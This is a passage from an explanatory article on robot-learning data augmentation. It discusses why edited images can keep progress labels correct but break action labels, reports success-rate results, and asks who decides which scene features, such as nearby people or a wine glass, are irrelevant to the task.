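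These rules would catch some of the mistakes in the cup example, but they keep only progress labels correct, not action labels. One edit classed as harmless puts a person's hand in front of the gripper. The task is still 60% complete, so the progress label is still correct, but the robot may need to stop. Another edit empties the gripper halfway through a lift. Xu and colleagues give that frame a negative label, which suits a reward model, but a policy trained on the same frame with its recorded action would learn to carry on without the cup.

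Adding the edited data raised average success on three simulated tasks from 72.2% to 80.6%, or from 75.1% to 86.8% when the reward model also received earlier images from the same attempt. On a real robot that fitted a block onto pegs, it added only 4 successes in 80 attempts, with or without the earlier images, which could be chance. These experiments combined harmless and failure edits, so they don't show whether any particular rule kept the labels correct.

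### Who decides that a feature is irrelevant?

The definition of a shortcut divides a scene into task-relevant factors u and task-irrelevant factors v. Which factors are relevant depends on what counts as doing the task well. Someone has to decide this, because the image and the recorded data don't determine it, and the criteria may include more than getting the cup onto the tray.

Adding a person near the table can change the correct action, because the robot's owner may want it to move more slowly when a hand is close. Researchers often treat people in the background as a distraction, so a policy that works just as well with someone there looks robust. If a team adds people to recorded images but keeps the original full-speed movements, it trains the policy to ignore them. Adding a wine glass beside the cup raises the same problem, since a careful demonstrator might lift the cup higher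 or take a wider path. None of the studies described here tested this concern by training a policy on such edits and then measuring whether it became less careful around real people or fragile objects.

The same reasoning applies to tests. Suppose an edit adds a wine glass near the cup and the policy's predicted path bends 3 cm away from the glass. A tester who measures only the average difference between actions would count this as reliance on a distractor, although the new path may be safer than the recorded one. A changed action is an error only if it falls outside A(s′, ℓ′), so a tester should decide before the test which changes are acceptable. For example, the tester might accept slowing down near a person but would reject reaching for the glass.

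When people disagree about whether something matters, they can ask the demonstrator, as in de Haan and colleagues' example of the driver and the dashboard light. A team could place a real glass beside the cup, ask several people to repeat the task with and without it, and compare their movements. If the glass consistently changes what they do, an action recorded without it may be the wrong label for an image that shows one.
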